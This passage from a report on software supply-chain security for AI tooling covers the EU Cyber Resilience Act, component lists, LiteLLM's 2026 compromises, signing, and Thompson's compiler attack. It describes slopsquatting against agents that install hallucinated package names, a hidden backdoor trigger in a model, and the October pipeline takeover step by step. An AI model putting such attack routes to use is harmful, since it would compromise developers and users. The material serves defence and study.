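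A clean report does not reduce this number, because the scanner would give the same report whether the software had no undisclosed flaws or 20. If flaws enter independently and at random, and systems have 9.4 on average, only about one system in 12,000 has none. Some of the flaws may be unreachable or minor, but a version scan can't show that either.

A clean report is still useful because removing known flaws protects a system from attackers who rely on published information, such as advisories. The first recorded attack on LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw came 36 hours after the alert. But the report becomes out of date as soon as somebody discloses another flaw, so operators need to repeat the scan even if they have pinned every package.

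Version matching is weakest against a new malicious release. After attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.8, a scanner would have found nothing wrong with that version until someone reported the malware and the database added an entry. Reachability analysis would not have helped either, because the malware ran without any call to LiteLLM.

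## Component lists and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Version matching works only for packages that the scanner knows about, so it needs a good list of what a product contains. A machine-readable version of this list is called a software bill of materials, or SBOM. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), officially Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, will require companies that sell software in the EU to draw up an SBOM for their products from December 2027. It also makes them responsible for the components they did not write.

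### Duties towards other people's code

Under the Act, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Manufacturers must exercise "due diligence" when they include third-party components, so that these do not compromise the product's security. This duty also covers open-source components that were never sold.

The amount of checking depends on the risk. The Act's introduction suggests looking for the CE mark (the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules), a history of regular security updates, and entries in public vulnerability databases. The manufacturer may also run extra security tests. The first three checks do not involve examining the component's code, and a new malicious release can pass the update-history and database checks, as LiteLLM 1.82.8 could have in March 2026.

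A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainer and deal with it in its own product. If the manufacturer writes a fix, it must share the code or documentation with the maintainer. This narrows the "responsibility gap" that OSTIF described after the Starlette flaw, because once these rules apply, every manufacturer using a flawed component will have a legal duty to protect its own customers, even if the maintainer does nothing.

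Products must also go on the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability counts as exploitable if an attacker could effectively use it under practical conditions, so manufacturers don't have to clear every alert from a scanner. For example, they could leave a flaw in an image library's TIFF reader if their product cannot open TIFF files, though that is difficult to establish for Python programs. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

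The component list must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", meaning the direct ones, which the developers chose themselves. This is a low minimum, because only about 2% of a Python package's dependencies were direct in the *PyPitfall* survey. The European Commission may later specify the list's format and contents. Authorities can ask to see the list, but manufacturers decide whether to show it to customers.

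The Act sets lighter rules for open-source software stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, if it helps develop the software, report exploited vulnerabilities. It cannot be fined. Individual volunteers are not stewards, because the definition covers only legal persons such as companies and foundations. People who only contribute code to someone else's open-source project have no duties under the Act.

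### The rules in force in December 2026

Only the reporting duty is in force so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For severe incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. A malicious release that runs code on users' machines fits the Act's description of a severe incident. LiteLLM had such a release six months before the duty began.

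The duties on due diligence, component lists and stewards start on 11 December 2027, a date the Commission confirmed in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Products already on the market before the duties start are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, and an ordinary security update usually doesn't count as a substantial modification. Some products could therefore remain on sale for years without a component list, although the reporting duty still applies to them.

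Manufacturers already have a practical reason to list their components, because the reporting duty also covers component flaws. Attackers have exploited the Starlette flaw, for example, and a manufacturer can't tell whether its products are affected unless it knows which of them contain Starlette. But the 24-hour reporting period starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploited vulnerability. Until December 2027, a company that has never listed its components may therefore have less to report than one that has.

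### Which AI products the Act covers

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", which can be hardware or software. The Commission published guidance on this term on 27 July 2026, according to *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, an article by the law firm CMS. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the term covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but not software they only access remotely. The table applies this guidance and the Act's text to typical AI products.

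| Product | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that people use only in a web browser | No |
| Chatbot app that people install on their phones | Yes, including the maker's own server software that the app needs |
| App that sends requests to another company's model | Yes for the app, no for the other company's service |
| Inference server that a company sells for customers to install | Yes |
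| Free inference server that its developers do not earn money from | No, but an organisation that supports it may be a steward |
| AI software that EU medical-device law covers | No |

Many AI services in this field are therefore outside the Act when people use them through a browser, even though they rely on the same packages as the installed versions. It is also unclear whether a component list must include a model's weights, because the Act defines software as computer code and a safetensors file contains only numbers and their descriptions.

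A separate EU law, the AI Act, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness, to be accurate, robust and secure. If a high-risk system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, its maker can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, which include the component list, and demonstrating this in its declaration of conformity. The maker must still meet the AI Act's rules on accuracy and robustness, which would cover a compiler bug like the one that made Claude drop its most likely word.

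According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act postponed its requirements for systems such as recruitment tools to 2 December 2027, nine days before the main part of the Cyber Resilience Act applies. The requirements for AI in products such as toys and lifts now apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment also added a provision, applicable since 2 August 2026, to align the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026).

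### A list for an invented product

Suppose a company sells a program that summarises contracts, and law firms install it on their own servers. A very short component list for the program might look like the one below. FastAPI and Starlette are real, and the other components are invented.

| Component | Version | Needed by | Top-level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 0.115.12 | The program | Yes |
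| Starlette | 0.46.2 | FastAPI | No |
| PDF reader | 4.2 | The program | Yes |
| Font library | 1.7 | PDF reader | No |
| Summary model | Commit 3f9a1c | The program | Yes |

When the Starlette flaw became public in May 2026, the company could have searched this list and found an affected version within seconds. The third column would have shown that the upgrade might have to come through FastAPI. A list with only the top-level dependencies would not have included Starlette, so somebody would have had to remember that FastAPI needs it and then find out which version the product contained.

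The model's entry contains little information about how it was made, and the two main list formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have added fields for these details. In CycloneDX, a developer can attach a model card that records the model's architecture, training datasets, performance figures and known limitations. SPDX has separate sets of fields for models and datasets. The dataset fields cover how the data was collected, its size, its known biases and whether it contains sensitive personal information.

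Such fields would make warnings about models easier to pass on. Nguyen and colleagues found that the flagged sentiment classifier on Hugging Face had been fine-tuned into 24 other models. If each had a list naming its base model, its users could find out that the warning applied to them. However, the person who fills in the fields may be mistaken or lying. A seller who has planted a backdoor can describe the training data, architecture and test scores truthfully and leave out the trigger.

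Model services and outside data do not fit easily into a list of installed packages. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) proposes categories for a wider inventory that covers data sources, pre-trained models, agents and services. Such an inventory could include Cloudflare or a rented model. The failure of either can stop an application, even though neither is installed in it.

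### How much list-making tools disagree

Because a product may have hundreds of components, most developers use programs that generate these lists from the project's files. Different programs often produce different lists for the same project.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) compared three popular component-list generators, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on JavaScript and Rust projects. The reference list for each project came from its lock file. The generators disagreed substantially about which dependencies to report. They disagreed more on projects without a lock file, and sometimes a generator produced an empty list. None ever filled in the supplier, a mandatory field.

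Much of the disagreement came from deliberate design choices, since the standards for component lists don't define precisely which dependencies to include. For example, Zhou and colleagues report that some generators search every folder of a project and pick up tools that developers use only for testing or publishing. Others record a package's version together with the type of computer it runs on, so the same package can appear under two different descriptions and fail to match a database entry.

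The projects themselves often lack the necessary information. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that 74.4% of detected packages had no explicit version in the project's files. Some generators try to fill these gaps by querying the package manager or installing the software. All the generators in the study were less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences.

These differences also affect security checks. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study by Imtiaz and colleagues in which nine tools examined the same application and reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies. The tools also used different sources of vulnerability data, so the range does not reflect missing components alone. Still, a company that bought the tool reporting 17 would have had a very different idea of its product from one that bought the tool reporting 332.

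Comparing two component lists gives a rough estimate of how many components both have missed. Suppose tool A finds 80 components, tool B finds 70, and 56 are on both lists. Tool B found 56 of A's 80 components, or 70%. If B also finds 70% of the components that A missed, then B's 70 components are 70% of the total, so the total is 100. The two lists together contain 94 components, so about six are missing from both.

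The true number is probably higher, because this estimate assumes that the tools miss components independently. Knight and Leveson found that even separately written programs did not fail independently. If both tools read the same declaration files, both will miss anything the files leave out, such as the code that SGLang's developers copied from vLLM. *Software Dark Matter* also cites large surveys in which many popular container images held manually installed software that common generators overlooked.

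Attackers may be able to influence a component list. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes a study in which attackers could manipulate generators that rely on declaration files by writing a file that the generator misread.

*Mind the Gap* warns that these tools could cause companies to break the Cyber Resilience Act without being able to tell. The Act's minimum requirement reduces this risk because it covers only top-level dependencies, which are the easiest to find, but an empty list would still fail it. Manufacturers can avoid many of the errors by generating the list from a lock file, or from the finished product after installation, and by treating a sudden drop in the number of components as a fault.

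### Warnings and paperwork

The best argument for component lists is that companies can use them to find out whom to warn. Many developers whose software contained LiteLLM in March 2026 did not know it, because another package had installed it. With an up-to-date list for every machine, their companies could have searched for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 instead of asking each team. Searching is faster, which matters because attacks can begin within two days of an alert.

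The Act also lets national authorities collect component lists from the manufacturers of one kind of product and combine them, in anonymised form, to see which software the EU depends on. This could identify a small open-source project that hundreds of products share and that needs more support. However, if manufacturers list only their top-level dependencies, the results will favour well-known packages such as FastAPI over the less visible ones they depend on, such as Starlette.

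A component list shows only what somebody declared or a tool detected. Even a complete and accurate list doesn't show that the components are sound. In March 2023, such a list for ChatGPT's server software would have included redis-py and its version, but the redis-py bug that leaked users' data did not enter the public catalogue until six days after the leak. A list of LiteLLM's packages would not have included Trivy, the scanner through which attackers stole its publishing token. The Act provides for voluntary programmes to assess the security of open-source components, which come closer to judging whether a component is sound. Provenance records can help establish where a file came from.

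Sceptics could object that the lists will become paperwork that costs companies money without making anyone safer. A manufacturer can meet the minimum with a file of top-level dependencies that it generates once for each release and never opens again. Customers may never see the file, and authorities are unlikely to request more than a small share of such files. If someone does run a scanner on the list, most of the alerts may be false, as 92% were in the sample that Zhou and colleagues checked.

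This is a good objection to the legal minimum but a weaker one to component lists in general. Generating a list automatically takes little effort, and the list is useful mostly on the few days when a serious flaw becomes public. Its usefulness then depends on whether somebody searches it and has the authority to order an upgrade. The Act helps by making manufacturers responsible for fixing vulnerabilities in components, which gives them a reason to keep their lists accurate so they can find and repair flaws quickly. Requiring lists to include transitive dependencies would help more, and the Commission has the power to specify what a list must contain.

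### Agents that install their own packages

All of these lists stay accurate only if a product's components don't change until the next release. An AI agent that can run commands may add components while it works. If a user asks it to draw a map, it may choose a mapping package, install it from PyPI and use it a few seconds later. Another user's agent, given the same request, may choose a different package. The manufacturer can't list either package before the release.

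Ordinary developer tools can also download packages that are not on a developer's own list. The plugin that infected a FutureSearch engineer's laptop in March 2026 had downloaded LiteLLM automatically, so the engineer's list of pinned packages did not prevent the infection.

The Cyber Resilience Act is a poor fit for AI agents that choose software packages themselves. Its introduction describes due diligence as something manufacturers do while designing and developing a product, but an agent may choose a package months later on a customer's computer. It is unclear whether the manufacturer has then "integrated" that component.

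An agent can also choose a package that does not exist. Language models sometimes invent plausible names, and an attacker can register such a name on PyPI and wait for people to install it, a practice called slopsquatting. In a study presented at USENIX Security 2025, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models to measure how often models invent names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The researchers collected 205,474 different invented names.

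In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, collecting 199,840 answers. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model with public weights, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between commercial and open models had disappeared in this small group. The best commercial models had hardly improved, since GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 3.6% in the earlier study.

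This is hard to measure. Churilov's first results were about a quarter higher than the later ones, partly because the check counted some correct code as wrong. A Python package can have one name for installation and another in the code (developers install Pillow but import PIL), and a simple check finds no package under the second name. Churilov then removed these cases and checked the remaining names against the live repositories twice, at least 12 hours apart. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have been trained on them, which would make the measured rates too low.

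Only about 1% of the 2,282 invented names had become real packages within six months, and some of those may belong to researchers or defenders. If 4% of package mentions are invented and 1% of invented names later become real, about one mention in 2,500 leads to such a package. This average understates the risk if attackers register the names that models invent most often. All five models invented the same 104 names, which made up 42% of all invented mentions according to Churilov's counts. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages, which the repositories had already removed.

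These figures describe models that write code in a single answer, not agents that can look things up. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error message and can correct itself, so most invented names do no harm. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no such error.

Checking that a package exists is a weak defence, because a wrong name can belong to an existing package. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own computer, using 300 prompts, some of which were designed to invite mistakes. Half of the wrong names already existed on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. Churilov would not have counted these as invented, since the packages existed when the models named them. The paper also tested a detector that added a second check, asked the model to try again and switched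 to another model if necessary. With this detector, the models produced code without wrong names for 76% of the prompts.

Operators have more reliable options than judging each package name. They can let an agent install packages only from a private collection that people have approved, although it will then fail at some tasks that need other software. If the agent has to use PyPI, they can make it ignore packages that are a few days old or less and run it in an isolated environment without access tokens. They can also record every package and hash that the agent installs, creating a component list for each run. If somebody later reports a package as malicious, the operator can use these lists to find the runs that used it, though the lists can't prevent a bad installation.

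## A signed malicious LiteLLM release in October 2026

Developers use digital signatures and provenance records to show where each component came from, since a component list doesn't include that information. LiteLLM began signing its container images after the March 2026 attack, but on 21 October an attacker used LiteLLM's own release pipeline to build, sign and publish a malicious version.

### The controls LiteLLM added after March

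The March attackers stole a long-lived PyPI token from a build environment that also ran a security scanner. On 30 March, LiteLLM announced a redesigned pipeline, which Dholakia describes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. The new pipeline ran scans and tests in isolated environments and published releases from a separate repository, so a malicious scanner could no longer read the publishing credentials. Users can't check this separation from outside, but it limits what an attacker gains by taking over one tool.

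LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing. To use it, a project registers one workflow, a file of build instructions in a particular GitHub repository, as its publisher. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity, and PyPI exchanges the statement for an upload token that expires after 15 minutes. A successful upload therefore shows that the registered workflow made it, but not who started the workflow or whether someone had changed its instructions beforehand.

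LiteLLM signed its container images with a private key that it stored. It also made the images' version tags on Docker Hub permanent, so nobody could point an existing version number at a different image. Permanent tags don't help if a version is malicious from the start, and they don't cover tags such as "latest", which are meant to be reassigned to different images.

The last control restricted approval of new versions to one account, which worked only on a particular laptop in LiteLLM's office, according to the German trade magazine IT-Administrator's *Gekaperte Pipeline verteilt Schadcode*. An attacker elsewhere could not have approved a release with a copied token. LiteLLM's *April Townhall Updates* lists relying less on any single credential as one aim of the redesign.

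### Sigstore, provenance records and SLSA

A stored signing key has the same weakness as a stored PyPI token, because a thief can copy it and use it later. Sigstore, a free public signing service, makes it possible to sign without storing a key. A build job on GitHub would use it like this:

1. The job gets a signed statement from GitHub that names its repository, workflow file and branch.
2. It creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to Sigstore along with the statement.
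3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the job's identity and expires after ten minutes.
4. The job signs the image, records the signature in a public log and throws away the private key.

The user checks that the signature matches the image, that the certificate names the expected workflow, and that the log entry dates from those ten minutes. Outsiders can detect the removal of an entry from the log. In October, LiteLLM was using Sigstore's signing program, cosign, but still with a stored key.

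A provenance record can name the source repository, the commit and the build instructions. The record is only as reliable as the process that writes it, so the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) standard defines three levels for builds.

| SLSA build level | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Honest mistakes, such as building the wrong commit |
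| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Changes to the file or the record after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds and keeps its signing key away from the build's own steps | A build that forges its own record |

Even a level 3 record can be incomplete, because SLSA requires the build service to record which instructions it ran but requires only a best effort at listing everything the build downloaded. The build levels also don't assess the source code. A separate SLSA source track covers controls on code changes, and its highest level requires two people to agree to each change. Dholakia's March announcement listed SLSA provenance as future work.

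### From a leaked key to a signed release

LiteLLM's first explanation of the October attack was partly wrong. The company had found an unfamiliar account on an internal LiteLLM server that was open to the internet, and it thought the attacker had taken GitHub tokens from that server's logs. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) and other reports repeated this. On 23 October, LiteLLM replaced that explanation with a root-cause analysis. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the revised sequence of events.

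On 27 May, a configuration file went into a public repository by mistake. It contained the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for running AI agents. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

The platform used a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation to propose code changes on GitHub. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker entered the platform with the master key and copied the token, which gave control over all of LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker then obtained the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights by pushing commits that made build jobs reveal their secrets.

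Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes the company's reason as "the temporary push for more frequent releases". On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

According to IT-Administrator, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection on a branch of the release repository and replace the workflow there. The new workflow fetched source code from Berri-AI/litellm, the attacker's look-alike of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm. LiteLLM's genuine pipeline then built and signed the attacker's code. The attacker also used a third account to delete the workflow's records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

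### Why several controls failed together

The later analysis shows that LiteLLM's controls were not very independent. The separate release repository, the protected branch and the engineers' accounts all belonged to one GitHub organisation, and a single owner's token gave access to all of them. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM had written that the attacker needed to defeat several independent controls.

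Two-person approval is a form of redundancy, so it protects poorly against failures with a shared cause. Suppose each of two engineers' tokens has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that an attacker gets both is one in 10,000. If stealing an owner's token leads to both, the chance is at least that of the owner's token being stolen, which may be one in 100. The laptop rule was stronger because the attacker could not have copied the laptop from a build job. An attacker with an owner's rights might still have been able to remove the rule, but this would have taken another step and might have alerted someone.

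The Agent Platform's access also violated the principle of least privilege. The platform only had to propose changes for people to review, but its token let it rewrite every repository. This put an experimental platform in the trusted computing base of every LiteLLM release, although no release needed it to build or run. Even a careful dependency audit of LiteLLM's packages and build tools would not have listed it.

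### Who received version 1.107.0

The attacker's files reached users through PyPI, Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean account of the incident, gives these times for 21 October:

| Source | Malicious version or tags | Available (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 1.107.0, in seven builds for different systems | 11:39 to 13:23 | 1 h 43 min |
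| Docker Hub | v1.107.0, latest, main-latest, main-stable | 11:46 to 14:20 | 2 h 33 min |
| GitHub's registry | The same four tags, on three images | 11:46 to 13:51 | 2 h 4 min |

The official container image had been safe in March, but in October the pipeline itself produced a malicious one. Anyone who had set their servers to fetch "latest" could have received it without choosing to upgrade. Customers of LiteLLM's private registry were not affected.

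*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware ran whenever Python started, like the malware in version 1.82.8 in March. The installer pip is a Python program, so using it to check for the bad version could run the malware again. LiteLLM told affected users to delete the malware's files before running Python or pip.

Wiz, a cloud security company, estimated about 49,000 downloads from PyPI, using a public database of download records. Park points out that this figure includes downloads by mirrors and build caches. According to The Vanguard USA, the news site The Record reported that the attack was believed to have hit tens of thousands of users. That number is reasonable for downloads but may be too high for users.

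Relative to LiteLLM's normal traffic, the download rate was lower than in March. Wiz puts the quarantine at 13:20, so the 49,000 downloads took place over 101 minutes, or about 485 a minute. The security company Socket gives LiteLLM's usual traffic as 23 million downloads a week, or about 2,280 a minute. The malicious version was therefore downloaded at about a fifth of the normal rate, compared with PyPI's estimate of 40–50% for the March attack. Both attacks fell on a weekday at about the same time of day. More users may have been pinning versions or delaying upgrades by October, but the two estimates come from different sources and the difference could have other causes.

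About four and a half hours after the data left the victims' machines, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon keys and checking which AI models the keys could access, presumably to run models at the victims' expense. In a few cases the attacker also listed the users and access rights in the victim's Amazon account. An operator who heard about the attack when PyPI acted and replaced all keys within two hours could have acted before the attacker tested them.

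### What the files and build records showed

The v1.107.0 tag in LiteLLM's public repository did not contain the malware, so an audit of the code there would not have found it. Checking the container image's signature would not have exposed it either, because LiteLLM's pipeline had signed the image with the company's key.

Help Net Security reports that the image's build record listed its source as Berri-AI/litellm, with a hyphen that the genuine name doesn't have. A person could easily have overlooked the hyphen, but a program comparing the two names exactly would have rejected the image.

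The best evidence about the PyPI files is a file-by-file comparison of the source archive on PyPI with LiteLLM's public repository, in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026). The archive did not match the v1.107.0 tag. It was closest to a commit made almost two hours after the tagged one, but five files differed. One was a settings file, where an extra line set the build tool to include another folder. That folder held the malware and was missing from the source archive, so the malware was only in the ready-built packages that most people install.

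A rule that PyPI's files must match the tagged source would have rejected 1.107.0, but it could also have rejected legitimate releases. The changes to the other four files were harmless, and Singh found the same changes in legitimate versions. The version number in the tagged code was 1.108.0. Users could rely on an exact comparison only if LiteLLM published exactly what it tags or listed every change its release process makes. For the ready-built packages, LiteLLM would also need reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces the same file.

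PyPI has accepted signed provenance records, called attestations, since November 2024. It is unclear whether the files for 1.107.0 had any. Even if they did, the records might not have helped, because the standard kind names the repository and workflow that uploaded the file, and the upload presumably came from LiteLLM's genuine release repository. The look-alike name would have appeared only in a record that also listed where the build got its source code.

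### Checks that could have stopped the release

Users could have made several checks before installing 1.107.0, with different results.

| Check | Result for version 1.107.0 |
|---|---|
| The hash is on a list made before the attack | Rejected, like any other new version |
| The image has a valid signature from LiteLLM's key | Accepted |
| The image's source is exactly BerriAI/litellm | Rejected |
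| The source archive on PyPI matches the public tag | Rejected, but some honest releases might be too |
| The version is at least one day old | Rejected, since it was gone within three hours |

Checking the source name would have caught this attack because the attacker left the look-alike name in the record. With the owner's token, the attacker could instead have built the release from malicious code on an obscure branch of the real repository. The source name would then have been correct, and users would also have had to check that the commit belonged to the main branch. Malicious code on the main branch could have passed that check too, but somebody would have been more likely to notice it.

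The attacker also controlled the build instructions, and at the lower SLSA levels the build's own steps may be able to write a false record. Level 3 prevents this, but a truthful level 3 record could have listed only LiteLLM's release repository and left out the code that the workflow downloaded. To be protected from this kind of attack, a user needs to know what the record covers as well as its level.

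Waiting a day to install new releases was the simplest check that would have worked. The October attack also partly eases the worry that nobody would find malware if all users waited, because several security companies spotted the malicious version within six minutes of its release, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*. PyPI took over an hour and a half longer to quarantine it, but a one-day delay would still have protected users.

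### How many users check

The share of users who check signatures or build records is unknown but probably small. When PyPI introduced attestations, pip did not check them, so users had to run a separate program to do so. People who install the newest version of everything are unlikely to do that, and PyPI's March estimate suggests that they account for a large share of LiteLLM's installs.

Checking container images also takes some work. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* explains how to check signatures by hand and how to make a Kubernetes cluster refuse any LiteLLM image without the right signature. Amazon's container services have no built-in check for cosign signatures, so customers have to add one to their own pipelines. Google's Binary Authorization can check signatures made with a stored key, but not the keyless kind LiteLLM uses now. LiteLLM made signing safer by giving up its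 stored key, but this left some customers without a check their cloud provider could run for them.

Under the guide's upgrade checklist, operators verify the new image and then try it in a test environment. With 1.107.0, a careful operator would have seen a valid signature and then started the malware during the test. The damage would have depended on what the test environment contained. Companies often copy real provider keys into test environments because the tests need to call real models, so it is worth giving tests their own keys with low spending limits.

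### What LiteLLM changed afterwards

LiteLLM began cancelling every token connected with its internal systems and suppliers, and on 23 October it replaced the key that had signed its images. It advises users to trust the old key's signature only on images published before the attack. Checking the signature alone doesn't enforce this, because the old key still produces valid signatures. Users also have to check the date, and Sigstore's public log is better evidence of it than a date supplied by whoever made the image.

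Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed its releases with short-lived certificates, so it no longer has a signing key that an attacker could steal. Users now check that the certificate names one exact workflow file on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. This would stop an attacker who built an image elsewhere, but it might not have stopped the October attack, because the certificate identifies the workflow by its location and the attacker changed the file's contents without moving it. If the changed file was on the main branch, which seems likely since the attacker had to switch off branch protection, the certificate would have looked normal. The identity that users check also doesn't include the repository that the workflow got its source code from.

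Operators also have to keep their own rules up to date. A Kubernetes policy can list several acceptable signers, and an image passes if it matches any of them. An operator who adds the new identity but leaves an old key on the list is still exposed to anyone who has that key. LiteLLM therefore tells users to remove the key it used between 24 October and 15 November once all their images have the new kind of signature.

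On 2 November, LiteLLM also announced a new release schedule and a trial of long-term support for one version. This could reduce the pressure to release often, which had led the company to relax its approval rule. On 23 November, it reported that the security company Trail of Bits had helped strengthen the software and that more fixes were coming.

### Signatures on model files

Developers can sign models much as they sign packages. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool computes a hash for every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list, either with an ordinary key or through Sigstore. Verification fails if someone has changed, removed or added a file. The signature therefore covers the settings and any Python code that comes with the weights, which matters for models that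 need the trust_remote_code option.

Checking a file's hash is practical even when the file is large. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 140 GB. A machine that reads and hashes 2 GB a second can check it in 70 seconds, which is short compared with the download.

Model signatures would help protect against someone taking over an abandoned account name on Hugging Face, because the new owner can't sign a model as the original author. A program that requires the original author's signature would reject the new owner's files, even if its developer had not pinned a commit. But the developer has to specify the expected signer in advance, because a program that accepts any valid signature would also accept the new owner's.

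Many operators run versions of a model that somebody else has compressed to fit on cheaper hardware. Compression changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches. The person who compressed the model can sign the result, but users then have to trust that person as well as the original author. A provenance record could name the original model and the program that converted it. If the conversion always gives the same result, a user could repeat it and compare the two files.

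Checking a claim about training is much harder. A record might state that a model came from a certain dataset and training program. To test this, a user would have to repeat the training, which costs too much for a large model. Even if the record were true, rounding differences could lead to different weights.

### The case for signing anyway

A signature proves where a release came from and shows that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but it doesn't show that the code is safe. Users may still take it as evidence of safety. After the October release, a sceptic could argue that signatures are worse than useless, because they made malicious code look official.

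Defenders of signing can reply that most attackers don't control the build pipeline. LiteLLM had three malicious releases in 2026. The attackers uploaded the two in March from outside the pipeline with a stolen token, so a user who required proof that LiteLLM's own workflow had built the files would have rejected both, if LiteLLM had been supplying such proof at the time. Only the October release would have passed that check. To produce it, the attacker needed 11 days, a rewritten workflow and several people's tokens, whereas a single publishing token had been enough in March.

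It is debatable how much harder signing made an attack. A system is only as secure as its easiest way in, and from 27 May the easiest way into LiteLLM was a key in a public repository. Signing closed the route that the March attackers had used, but not this one. It still helped by forcing the attacker through the pipeline, which gave the team more chances to notice signs of an attack, such as a new workflow file or an unplanned release, though the team did not use them in time.

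Signatures and build records can also speed up an investigation. The build record on the image identified the look-alike repository, even though the attacker had deleted the workflow's logs. An attacker cannot delete entries from Sigstore's public log without being noticed. Developers can watch this log for signatures they did not expect, and if they find one, they know which file to withdraw and whom to warn. In October, the entry would have looked like an ordinary release, so to catch it, somebody at LiteLLM would have had to know that no release was due that morning.

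## Hidden code that source review misses, from Thompson's compiler to xz

A signature shows where a file came from, and a version scan shows whether anyone has reported a flaw in it. To learn what the code does, somebody has to read it. X41 D-Sec found the Starlette flaw this way, while reading vLLM's code. But the source code people read can differ from the files computers run, which other programs build from it. In both 2026 attacks on LiteLLM, the attackers changed only the published packages, so the public source code stayed clean.

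### A compiler that hides its own changes

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic account of this gap in a lecture for the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a compiler can put a secret password into a program without leaving a trace in any source code. The argument has four steps:

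1. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, and the copy can carry any amount of extra code with it.
2. A compiler can know things that its source code no longer states. The C compiler is written in C, so an older version compiles each new one. To teach it that "\v" means a vertical tab, a programmer first writes the tab's number, 11, into the source and compiles it. After that the source only needs to say that "\v" means "\v", and the number survives in the compiled program.
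3. Someone changes the compiler so that it recognises the Unix login program and adds a second password to it. Anyone who reads the compiler's source would notice this change.
4. The same person adds another change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and put both changes into the new compiler. They compile this version once and then delete both changes from the source.

Anyone who compiles the clean source with this compiler gets another tampered compiler, which also tampers with the login program. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and that no amount of checking source code would help. The same trick could work in any program that processes other programs, and even in a processor's microcode.

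Thompson did build such a compiler but never released it outside the company. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made it grow by one byte with each recompilation. Its users noticed the extra bytes and experimented until the self-copying stopped, perhaps without realising what they had found.

Criminals have used simpler versions of Thompson's attack. In 2009, a virus called Induc infected installations of the Delphi compiler, which then infected every program they compiled. In 2015, developers downloaded a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools that added malicious code, now known as XcodeGhost, to the apps they built. The security company FireEye estimated that it infected more than 4,000 apps.

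### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler, a security researcher, developed a way to test for Thompson's attack from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Suppose we want to check a compiler, A. We need A's source code, the source code of its parent (the compiler that supposedly built A) and a second, trusted compiler, T. The test then goes like this:

1. Rebuild A exactly as its makers say they built it, and check that the result is identical to A.
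2. Compile the parent's source code with T. Call the result B.
3. Compile A's source code with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

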